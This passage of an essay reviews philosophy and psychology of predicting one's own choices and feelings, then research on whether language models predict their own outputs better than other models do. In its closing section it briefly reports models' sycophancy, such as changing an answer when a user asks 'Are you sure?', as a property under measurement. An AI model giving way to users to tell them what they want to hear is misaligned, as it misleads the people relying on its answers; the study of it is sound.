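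Krista Lawlor defends a different account in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009). She discusses a woman who is unsure whether she wants another child. The woman could list the reasons for and against and still not know. She may do better to imagine having a baby, notice how she reacts, and infer from her reactions what she wants. Quassim Cassam builds on this in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). He thinks inference is especially important for what he calls substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing one's character or values, as opposed to knowing that one believes it is raining. He objects that people are less reasonable than accounts like Moran's require. For example, a man can conclude that money doesn't matter and still mind very much when a colleague earns more.

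The two accounts probably describe different occasions, and which one applies affects what the woman can say about her past. If she discovered a value, she presumably had it last week and would have acted on it if she had come across a runaway trolley. If she made up her mind today, her answer is no evidence about last week, but it may still be good evidence about what she will do from now on, provided she doesn't change her mind.

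It can be hard to tell whether imagining a trolley case revealed a value you already had or helped you form one. People's verdicts on trolley cases depend partly on the order in which they read the cases, and this is as true of professional philosophers as of other academics. We would expect this if people partly formed their views as they went along, but someone with a settled value might also apply it differently after seeing another case.

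Thomson is a clear example of someone making up her mind. For decades she thought the bystander was permitted to divert the trolley, but in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she argued that he wasn't. She added a third track, which would let him turn the trolley onto himself. If he wouldn't do that, she argued, he can't decently make someone else die for his good deed. A reader who imagines the third track may discover that she wouldn't turn the trolley onto herself. But if she then decides that she shouldn't pull the original lever either, she has changed her view in response to an argument.

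### Predicting a choice while making it

Someone who imagines the trolley problem doesn't have a real lever to pull, so she can keep her imagined decision separate from her real ones. This is harder with a choice she really faces. If she imagines deciding whether to go to a party tonight, she may make the real decision in the process.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. In his view, a person who is choosing between several acts can't coherently assign probabilities to her performing them. One argument for this starts with someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that she will go to a party. On a common way of measuring probabilities, she should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she goes. But she can make sure that the ticket pays, and owning it gives her a new reason to go. So the price she would pay no longer measures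 what she expected before anyone offered her the bet.

Alan Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that the problem is using bets to measure belief. She can have an opinion about what she will do even if betting on it would disturb the choice. She may have had one before she began to deliberate, and it would be strange if it vanished while she deliberated and then came back. Hájek seems right. A smoker deciding whether to have a cigarette may be fairly sure that he will.

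Levi is still right that a prediction doesn't settle what to do. If the smoker stops deliberating because he is 90% sure he will smoke, he makes the same mistake as Moran's gambler.

Announcing a prediction can also change the choice. Suppose Tom imagines tomorrow's staff meeting and predicts that he will shout at his manager. If he keeps this to himself, he will shout. If he tells his sister that he will shout, he will feel embarrassed and stay quiet. But if he tells her that he will stay quiet, he will stop being careful and shout. Neither announcement would come true, although he will certainly either shout or stay quiet.

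He might avoid the problem by announcing a probability. If his chance of shouting falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the chance he announces rises from 0 to 1, then announcing one half will be accurate. But he would have to know how he reacts to his own announcements, so he would have to imagine both the announcement and the meeting.

Tom's original self-simulation was accurate in one sense, because it showed that he was disposed to shout. Telling his sister about it gave him a chance not to. Announcing a prediction can also make it more likely to come true, since a person who says she would pull the lever may feel bound to do it. This may be why forecasting seemed to lower the students' real prices in the mug experiment.

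### Where the knowledge comes from

Daydreams rarely teach anyone much, because the dreamer can make anything happen. Amy Kind argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* (2016) that people can learn from imagination if they restrict it in two ways. They have to keep the imagined world like the real one except where they have chosen to change it, and then work out what follows from the change. One of her examples is Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling cattle by picturing how the animals would move through it.

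Timothy Williamson makes a similar case in *Knowing by Imagining* (2016). A man who wonders whether he could jump across a stream chooses to imagine the jump, then lets the scene develop without choosing where he lands, guided by his experience of jumping. Williamson thinks this ability would have helped our ancestors, who needed to judge such things without trying them. Applied to the trolley problem, his account suggests that someone should choose the scene and then let their response come without steering it. This is difficult when one response would be more flattering than another.

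Shannon Spaulding objects in *Imagination Through Knowledge* (2016) that imagination by itself can't tell people which possibilities are likely. The woman can picture herself pulling the lever, freezing, or shouting to the workers, and all three may be equally vivid. If she settles on pulling because she knows she is usually calm in emergencies, she is relying on background knowledge to choose. A defender of self-simulation can answer that she doesn't need to choose between pictures if her own decision process produces the response. But this assumes that people run that process off-line, and the evidence on that is mixed.

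Spaulding's objection is stronger against inferring a value from the response. Someone who finds that she would pull the lever still needs to know how people with other values would respond, and she can't learn that by imagining only her own response. In the invented example, 78% of other people would pull it too. Without some idea of that number, she can easily mistake a very common reaction for a distinctive part of her character.

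L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. People who have never had such an experience can't accurately imagine what it would be like, and they may judge it by values they won't hold afterwards.

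Killing someone may well be an experience of this kind. Paul's argument doesn't much weaken the woman's prediction that she would push the man, because she would make that choice with her current values. It does more to weaken her predictions about how she would feel a year later and whether she would still think she had done the right thing. She could ask soldiers who have killed people, and they might tell her that many of them came to regret it. A prediction based on their answers would be theory-based, and Paul objects that relying on such evidence leaves out what the experience would be like for the person who has to choose.

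## Do people do what they imagine they would do?

Someone who imagines the trolley problem will probably never face a real one, so she can't easily check her forecast of what she would do. To test such forecasts, researchers need a situation that they can both describe to people and put people in. They usually describe it to one group and put a different group in it, because a person who has just made a forecast may try to live up to it, as the students in the mug experiment perhaps did. This design shows whether forecasts are right on average, but not which people were wrong about themselves, since nobody both forecasts and acts.

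### Choosing who gets hurt

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley problem with mice. One at a time, 192 students at Ghent University entered a laboratory where a shock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, as the students learned straight afterwards. Of these students, 16% did not press the button. Of another 83 students, who read a description of the experiment instead, 34% said they wouldn't press it.

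So students were more willing to sacrifice the single mouse than they would have predicted. Both groups came from the same pool, so the two rates also limit how reliable individual predictions could have been. If 34% would have predicted that they wouldn't press, and only 16% didn't press, then at most 16/34 of those predictions, or 47%, could have come true. Predictions of pressing would have been more reliable, since at least 76% would have come true even if everyone who predicted not pressing had pressed.

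The students in the laboratory said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shocks would come, and someone who suspects a trick may press more readily. But only 12 were certain, most felt very uncomfortable, and the results were much the same when the researchers accounted for this scepticism.

Bostyn and colleagues also asked whether answers to ordinary hypothetical dilemmas predicted what students did. All the students had rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten imaginary cases. Each extra point on the five-point scale roughly doubled the odds that students who only read about the mice would say they would press, but the ratings had no clear relationship with what students did when they faced the mice. The psychologists Evans and Brandt pointed out that this doesn't prove a difference between the groups. They tested for one directly and didn't find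 it. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed and said that the experiment had been far too small for that test.

Even a firm result here would have been weak evidence about self-prediction, because students judged what was appropriate in the ten dilemmas rather than what they would do, and the dilemmas were about other situations. The 34% and the 16% are the better test, because those students considered the same choice.

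Bostyn later ran a version with human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), he and other colleagues gave 794 participants a choice between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and having a third person receive it instead. This time the shocks were real. As Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants who wanted to redirect the shock had to walk up to the third person and press a button on their shoulder. All the participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. The paper describes these answers as moderately good predictors of the real choice, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest".

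After watching the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again with the same people. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly, and Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. If that is right, forecasting her first choice perfectly, or relying on her record of it, would not have helped a participant forecast her second. People imagining a trolley case usually imagine it happening once, to people with no history.

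Answers to hypothetical dilemmas can give some indication of how people will act, even years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four to five years before, and gave them new ones in which the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses. People who had consistently chosen the smaller loss of life in the old problems were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the smaller loss of money every time. The real stakes were much lower than the imagined ones, though. Dickinson also describes the results of the work with mice, which Bostyn and others repeated in 2025, as mixed.

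All these choices were about how to distribute harm among other people. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) looked at a more ordinary temptation, profiting from someone else's pain. Each of 20 participants met a stranger, felt a mild sample shock and received a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, they could pay up to £1 to weaken or prevent a shock to the stranger, and at the end a random multiplier could turn whatever they had left into as much as £200. They watched the stranger's hand react on video. The stranger was working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks beforehand. Participants kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people, who read a short description and said what they would do, would have kept an average of £1.53.

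Part of this gap may come from how the researchers asked. The description offered a choice between spending the £20 to prevent the shocks and keeping it at the other person's expense, while people in the laboratory made twenty small decisions and could compromise on each. But most outsiders also predicted the wrong direction. Of 88 people who heard about both versions, 74% expected participants to keep less when the money and the pain were real.

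FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three increasingly realistic versions of the imagined task. One group read a longer description, and another worked through the twenty rounds on a computer with imaginary money. A third did nearly everything the original participants had done, including meeting the stranger and feeling the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each step, and the third group kept about as much as people with real money had.

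That group had only 15 members, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that an imagined decision can resemble a real one even when nothing depends on it, provided the imagined situation is detailed enough. This is encouraging for self-simulation, because it suggests that the errors come from the inputs rather than the decision process. But it doesn't help the woman in bed very much, since no experimenter is there to give her the details. FeldmanHall and colleagues describe the richer versions as leaving people with less to simulate.

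Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould found an error in the opposite direction in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011). They gave students a maths test on a computer and told them that pressing the space bar would reveal the answer. Other students read about the test and predicted, question by question, whether they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the others predicted. They were also more agitated, judging by measures such as heart rate and sweat on their palms, and this agitation seemed to help keep them honest.

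People sometimes imagine themselves as better than they are, and sometimes as worse. When the money was real, they kept more of it than forecasters expected. When they had a real chance to cheat, they felt nervous and cheated less than forecasters expected. In both cases, the real situation probably produced a feeling that the description didn't.

### Speaking up

People's predictions are furthest off when they expect to object to something. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three offensive questions, such as whether women should wear bras to work. Of these, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question. Woodzicka and LaFrance then interviewed 50 women who thought they were applying for a research assistant job, and asked 25 of them the same questions. All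 25 answered every question.

The two groups also differed in the emotions they described. Among the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% expected to be afraid. Among those who went through it, 16% said they had been angry and 40% said they had been afraid. The forecasters had imagined the wrong emotion, and an angry woman will probably behave differently from one who is frightened and wants the job.

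*Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2009) tested 120 students who weren't black. Some sat in a room with a black man and a white man who they thought were fellow participants. The black man bumped the white man's knee on his way out, and in some sessions the white man then made a racist remark. Other students, the forecasters, only read about the scene or watched a video of it, and predicted how upset they would be. Both groups were also asked to pick one of the two men as a partner for a task. After a racist remark, 63% of the students in the room chose the white man, compared with 17% of the forecasters. The students in the room were also much less upset than the forecasters expected to be.

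Later experiments have found similar gaps. In *Let's Not, and Say We Would* (2015), Jennifer Randall Crosby and Johannes Wilson report that nearly half of the people who imagined hearing a homophobic slur said they would confront the speaker, but none of those who heard it did. In Amsterdam, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) had a researcher ask 149 students to write a recommendation of a distressing and possibly harmful experiment for their friends. The students could also report him to an ethics committee. Of 138 other students who read about this, 4% expected to write the recommendation and 65% expected to report him. Of the students who were asked, 77% wrote it and 9% reported him.

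Such choices look simpler in a description than they are. Someone reading about a racist remark knows that the remark is the point of the story and has time to decide what a decent person would do. If she hears one in person, she has to work out whether she heard correctly and whether anyone else will respond, and the moment for objecting may pass before she decides what to do.

Some forecasters may also have known they would keep quiet but preferred not to admit it. In that case, they may have simulated their responses accurately and misreported them. These experiments can't rule this out, because they measure only what people say they would do.

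### Why people predict their peers better

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, found that people often predict others' behavior more accurately than their own. This suggests that their errors about themselves don't come simply from being bad at imagining such situations. Epley and Dunning asked Cornell University students whether they and their peers would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale, then compared the answers with what students did. They made the same comparison for a request to give some of a $5 payment to charity, and for a two-player game for money in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish.

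| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for their peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Average donation out of $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

At most 52% (43/83) of the students who expected to buy a daffodil could have been right. If the students had predicted that they would do what they thought others would do, their predictions would have been too high by 13 percentage points on average instead of 40.

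Epley and Dunning think people neglect base rates (how often people in general do something) when they predict their own behaviour. Students who learned what others had given used the information to predict their peers but largely ignored it when predicting themselves. The behaviour of strangers may seem irrelevant to someone who has just imagined the charity's collector and found herself reaching for her purse.

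People can ignore their own record in the same way. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. People asked to think aloud while making such predictions mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned earlier projects. The optimism disappeared when people had to recall how long similar work had taken and explain how the new task might go the same way, but not when they only recalled the earlier work.

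For predictions like these, people would have done better to consult a diary than to imagine what they would do. The comparison is less clear for a situation someone has never faced, because her diary has no entry about it and she has to rely on what others have done.

### Predicting feelings

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. In many of their experiments, people overestimated how strongly and for how long events would affect their feelings, an error Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. For *Immune Neglect* (1998), they and their colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. The assistant professors expected a large difference. But people whose tenure had been decided within the past five years were about equally happy whether or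 not they had received it.

One reason seems to be that people imagine the event but overlook what else they will be doing. In *Focalism* (2000), Wilson and colleagues asked students how they would feel in the days after their football team won or lost. Students who had first estimated how much time they would spend on other activities, such as studying and eating with friends, expected the result to affect them less. People can therefore improve their forecasts by also imagining their everyday activities.

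Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that the impact bias arises partly because researchers ask mismatched questions. If I ask how happy you will be if your candidate wins, you may take me to mean how happy you will be about the election. If I ask after the election how happy you are in general, you will also take into account your headache and your rent. Your forecast could have been right about your feelings about the election, which I didn't measure. In the four steps of self-simulation, the researcher would be making a mistake in the last one, *g*. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears when the two questions match, so the mismatch probably explains only part of it.

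The size of the error also depends on what one means by accuracy. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed earlier experiments to see whether people who expected to feel better than others were right. The correlation between expected and actual feelings was about .28, so people knew a little about how their reactions would differ from other people's.

Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues compared self-simulation with a stranger's report in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Before a five-minute speed date, women at a university saw either the man's profile and photograph or only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and predicted how much they would enjoy theirs. Their predictions were off by about half as much when they saw the other woman's rating. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another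 student's judgement of them. Most people still believed that information about the event would be a better guide than another person's report.

The profile gave each woman something to imagine, but a profile leaves out most of what makes five minutes with someone pleasant. The other woman had met the man, so her rating reflected the effect of everything the profile omitted, even though the rating itself didn't describe him. Another woman's rating can be this useful only if the two women react alike, which was likely because both were students at the same university.

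### Imagining not knowing something

In most of these experiments, the forecasters lacked something that the real situation would have contained. People also have trouble imagining a situation without something they already know. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. They judged that ending more likely than people who hadn't read it did. This effect, called hindsight bias, hardly changed when Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending.

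With Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff also tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. When they tried to recall their estimates weeks or months later, they tended to remember higher numbers than they had given for events they believed had happened.

The adults who pretended not to know the solution at Battleship did much better, perhaps because they could ask at each move what someone with a half-empty board would try. Someone estimating how likely an ending once seemed has no such sequence of moves to follow. She can get part of the way by explaining how the war might have ended differently, which reduces the bias. (Language models also have difficulty simulating ignorance.)

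Hindsight bias may also make it harder to learn from failed self-predictions. A woman who expected to object to a racist remark but kept quiet might later remember being less sure than she had been, and so underestimate how wrong her prediction was.

### What goes wrong in the simulation

A single experiment rarely shows why people mispredicted themselves. The women who imagined the harassing interview had few details to go on, weren't frightened, and may have wanted to think well of themselves. Any of these could explain the result. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that changed one of these factors and kept the others the same.

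Forecasts often improved when researchers added detail to the imagined situation. The football fans made more accurate forecasts after thinking about the rest of their week, and the people with imaginary money behaved more like those with real money as the task became more lifelike. But a person has to know which details to add, and few of those who imagined shocking a stranger would have thought to imagine doing it a second time.

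Missing feelings are harder to supply by description, but a person can already have similar feelings when she makes a prediction. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues (2012) found that people overestimated how willing they would be to do something embarrassing in public for money, such as dancing in front of a class. People were less willing to agree to a hypothetical performance if the researchers had first frightened them with something unrelated to dancing. This fits the idea that a calm person runs her decision process in the wrong emotional state. It also suggests that the woman in bed will predict her response to footsteps better on a night when she is already uneasy.

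People may also describe their imagined response in a flattering way, and imagining richer details or stronger feelings may not correct this. The best evidence is that Epley and Dunning's students predicted their peers' behavior fairly well. They apparently knew how people behave in such situations but made an exception for themselves. Flattery doesn't explain why students expected to cheat more than they did. It might explain the results with mice, if refusing to hurt an animal sounds kinder than hurting one to spare five. Bostyn and colleagues mention this possibility, and also the simpler one that people have no experience of such choices.

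Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, propose another explanation of the result with the mice. They think people may weigh the options in the same way whether the situation is real or imagined, and that the real situation only changes how readily they act, which psychologists call a response bias. On this view, the forecasters weighed the options correctly but used the wrong threshold for acting. If everyone's threshold shifted by about the same amount, the error would be comparatively easy to correct.

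### When a forecast is worth correcting

People's predictions can be too high or too low on average, or they can fail to identify who will do more than whom. Epley and Dunning separated these errors in *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006). On average, people overestimated how well they would behave and were less biased about their peers. But self-knowledge still gave them real information, because their self-predictions were better than their predictions about peers at distinguishing those who would do something from those who wouldn't.

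An average error can be subtracted by anyone who knows how large it is. If forecasts and acts vary from person to person by about the same amount, the best simple correction is

corrected forecast = average act + *r* × (her forecast − average forecast),

where *r* is the correlation between forecasts and acts. Suppose a student expects to give $4 of her $5 to charity. In Epley and Dunning's experiment, the average forecast was $2.44 and the average gift was $1.53. If *r* were .5, her corrected forecast would be $1.53 + 0.5 × $1.56, or $2.31. If *r* were 0, she should ignore her own forecast and expect to give $1.53. If it were 1, she should expect to give $3.09, because her forecast would be wrong only by the amount that everyone's was.

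A correlation of about .5 is realistic for familiar behaviour. Paschal Sheeran (2002) combined the results of several hundred studies, many of them about health, and found an average correlation of .53 between what people intended to do and what they did. Part of this correlation comes from people carrying out their plans, so it doesn't measure only foresight. A person who asks herself whether she will go running tomorrow has been through many similar mornings and knows roughly how she will feel. Self-simulation should work best in familiar situations like this, but she could also predict well by remembering what she usually does.

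To correct a forecast of their own behavior, people need to know what others did in the same kind of situation. A general rule such as "assume you will behave worse than you think" would not have fixed all these forecasts, because people gave less to charity than the forecasts suggested but also cheated less, and they were more willing to sacrifice a mouse. Someone who expects to object to an offensive question can learn from the 25 women who answered it, but nobody has measured how many people would really push the man off the footbridge, so someone imagining that case has no such group to compare herself with.

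## Can a language model predict its own responses better than another model can?

A researcher can have the same language model both predict a response and produce it, instead of using a separate group for each. She can ask the model how it would respond to a prompt, then submit that prompt in a fresh conversation, where the model has no record of the earlier question. She can repeat this thousands of times. She can also train a second model on the first one's responses and test whether it predicts them as well as the first model does.

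Binder and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Developers have since replaced all four with stronger models, but researchers build on this study or dispute it in much of the later work on self-prediction.

### One item from the test

Another item used the unfinished sentence "Early in 1931, the". One model continued it with "Kingdom of Nejd", so when asked what the second character of its response would be, it should answer "i". A model that would have written "Bank of England" should answer "a". The right answer depends on how the particular model would continue the sentence, so knowing about 1931 is not enough.

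The researchers asked for the second character of the response rather than the whole response, because a model could produce the whole response by ignoring the hypothetical wording and completing the sentence. To give the second character, it has to do something further with the response. In other questions, they asked whether the response would start with a vowel, whether the next number in a series would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions.

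The models had to answer without chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Otherwise, a model could have written "Kingdom of Nejd" and then copied the second letter. Binder and colleagues suspected that the basic ability doesn't depend on written reasoning, and left studying chain of thought for later work.

The answers to some of these questions are easy to guess. If a model continues number series with an even number 80% of the time, it can score 80% by always predicting "even". The researchers therefore compared each model's score with a baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question. To beat the baseline, a model needs some idea of how the responses vary from one prompt to the next.

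The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with their correct answers. The prompts came from six sources, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and science questions. They then tested the models on prompts from six other sources, such as lists of animals and sentences from stories. The properties to be predicted stayed the same, so a model that had learned to give the second character of its completions of Wikipedia sentences now had to do so for its completions of animal lists.

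### Predicting itself and predicting another model

Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new sources from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain probably came from learning to answer at all, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. Untrained models can also misunderstand the task. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that models predicted their own outputs poorly. In one of its examples, a model was supposed to predict its reply to someone called Eliza, but instead asked the user, Annie, whether she wanted to change her name.

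Refusals matter less when the other model has had the same training. Binder and colleagues first trained Llama to predict itself. Because this changed Llama's behaviour slightly, they recorded the trained Llama's responses and trained GPT-4o to predict those, using the same number and mix of examples. On the new sources, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself at 49.4% and Llama predicted GPT-4o at 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points, perhaps because it was a weaker model.

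To test whether GPT-4o just needed more examples of Llama's behaviour, the researchers varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, well below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

They also tested whether the models knew how likely their different responses were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Its forecast of the second letter should then be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training examples contained only the most likely response, so the model could have learned from them to predict "a", but not that "a" had a 70% chance. Even so, after training, Llama's forecasts for lists of animals were fairly close to the real frequencies. The average gap fell from 23.0 points to 8.7, but only to 21.3 with cross-prediction training. This suggests that Llama used something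 besides the examples, though its advantage was unclear for some other properties, such as whether it would make the wealth-seeking choice.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took GPT-4o after it had learned to predict its own responses and trained it on 1,000 ordinary responses by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. Suppose GPT-4o used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". Asked to predict the second letter of its response, it would still say "o" if it had memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, but "h" if it ran its current decision process. On prompts where the response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

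We'd expect this from self-simulation, because changing *f*, the model's usual computation, also changes the result of running *f* on an imagined prompt. But the model was still wrong about its new responses most of the time. When the researchers used more than 1,000 of Claude's responses, models began to lose the ability to predict themselves.

Newer models can learn the same task. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four of them on 30,000 examples like Binder's and tested them on new categories of behaviour.

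| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

These scores are much higher than those from 2024, although the questions weren't identical. Gemma and DeepSeek were also well above the baseline before any training. But the table has no scores for outsiders trained on the same examples, so it doesn't tell us whether these models have an advantage in predicting themselves. (The training also did almost nothing for their forecasts of how they tend to behave across many situations.)

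### Why long responses are harder to predict

Binder and colleagues' models did badly at predicting their own long responses. They couldn't beat the baseline at predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, whether their film review would be positive, or roughly how many words an answer would take. The trained GPT-4o did no better than the baseline even at predicting the third word of a short response.

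The two-step self-simulation that the researchers proposed would explain this. A model that computes its response in the earlier layers of a forward pass has to retain the response without outputting it and still have enough layers left to identify a letter in it.

A 500-word story takes several hundred forward passes, and each pass uses the words produced by earlier ones. The detective's name may depend on whether the story opens in a harbour or a police station, which the model doesn't settle until it writes the opening. To predict the name by simulating the story, the model would have to fit all those passes into a single pass with a fixed number of layers. A person asked for the fortieth sentence of a speech she hasn't written has a similar problem, but she can think for an hour before answering.

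The failures are weaker evidence for the two-step mechanism than they may seem, because almost any method of prediction would work less well on a long story than on a single word. A model relying on general beliefs about its style would also have trouble predicting the detective's name.

The models also showed no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether a model would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

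Llama therefore became fairly good at predicting itself here, but no better than an outsider. Both models may have learned something like "Llama gives way on hard questions", which would be a theory-based prediction. Self-simulation would be difficult because the model would have to work out its first answer, imagine the user's doubt and then work out its second answer, all before writing anything. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone how a model reached its prediction, so they also need the outsider's score.

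### Whether similarity explains the advantage

An outsider could also do worse because it was trained differently, rather than because it lacks access to the other model's workings. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, which trained them on different text. When GPT-4o predicts how Llama would complete a sentence, its prediction may be biased towards its own completion, and 30,000 examples may not be enough to correct this. A model much more like Llama might have predicted Llama's responses nearly as well as Llama itself did.

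Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that takes similarity between models into account. They studied 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in the random numbers they started training with, which makes them about as similar as language models get.

Their method uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any sentence. Researchers can therefore measure which of two sentences a model favours without asking it anything. For sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, the model's direct preference is

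log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂).

This is positive if the model assigns the first sentence a higher probability. The researchers then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers, and compared the probabilities of those answers in the same way. They averaged over both orders of the sentences because models often favour whichever option comes first. This gave them a stated preference to compare with the direct one.

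If a model consults its own preferences when it answers, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow a twin's. In the first experiment, Song and colleagues looked at 294 pairs of sentences on which the models didn't all agree. The correlation between a model's stated and direct preferences never exceeded .25. A model's stated preferences followed its own direct preferences no more closely than they followed those of its twins and near relatives. The correlation was significantly lower only between unrelated models, by .03. After the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' direct preferences were, models' stated preferences followed their own direct preferences slightly less closely than that similarity would predict.

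In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, for which models couldn't agree merely because they all knew the right answer. Again, the researchers found no sign that a model had special access to its own preferences.

Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, and they asked which sentence was better, not what the model would write, so their result isn't a failed replication of the 2024 one. A model could reasonably answer their question using what it has learned about English grammar. Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's models may have shown an advantage because they were trained in self-prediction, and because the two models in each pair weren't matched for similarity.

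The similarity explanation is a stronger objection to privileged access than to self-simulation. Suppose a twin of Llama predicted Llama's responses as well as Llama did. The twin could have done this by running its own decision process on the prompt and getting nearly the same result. Neither model would then have access to anything the other lacked, but both could still be simulating. If models predict each other by simulation, their accuracy should increase with their similarity. Song and colleagues found a trend of this kind, but shared knowledge of English could also produce it.

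The low correlations within single models are a bigger problem for self-simulation. If a model used its ordinary process to answer a question about two sentences, its stated preferences should resemble its direct ones. Untrained models seem to usually answer such questions in some other way, at least when the questions are about grammar.

A researcher could separate the explanations by repeating Binder's experiment with a twin of Llama as the outsider, given the same 30,000 examples. If the twin still predicted Llama's responses clearly worse than Llama did, similarity would be a poor explanation for Llama's advantage.

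*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compares two unrelated small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model trained on true and false claims about how its own behaviour would change if the prompt were different, and on similar claims about the other model. In both cases, the outsider did as well as the model itself, so being different doesn't always put the outsider at a disadvantage. But these questions are more like "Would you change your answer if the user objected?" than the question about the second character, and Binder and colleagues also found no advantage on questions like that. Models may only have an advantage when the question concerns a short response to a single prompt. There are exceptions to this pattern. *Would this change your answer?* cites other researchers who found a self-advantage when models predicted the effect of hints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),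 a survey, describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed, which seems right.

### Predicting a decision that takes reasoning

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so predicting their next word doesn't help much in predicting what they'll decide. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict where its reasoning will lead. This test is one of four tasks in Introspect-Bench, which they gave to about ten models without training them in self-prediction.

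Naphade and colleagues use the term "self-simulation" differently from Binder and colleagues. They mean that a model writes out its reasoning and looks at the result. They forbid this during the forecast because they want to know what the model can tell without it. Binder and colleagues mean a process inside a single forward pass, which may be how a model succeeds when it isn't allowed to write. So when Naphade and colleagues say they have ruled out self-simulation, this applies only to the written kind.

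For the moral task, the researchers had a model generate 750 dilemmas by combining six conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, with different relationships, settings and complications. They kept the 196 on which three models strongly disagreed. Each model under test then reasoned through each dilemma in writing ten times, each time giving the probability that it would choose option A. The average of these ten probabilities was the outcome to predict. In separate conversations, the model either answered the dilemma immediately or predicted what it would conclude after reasoning.

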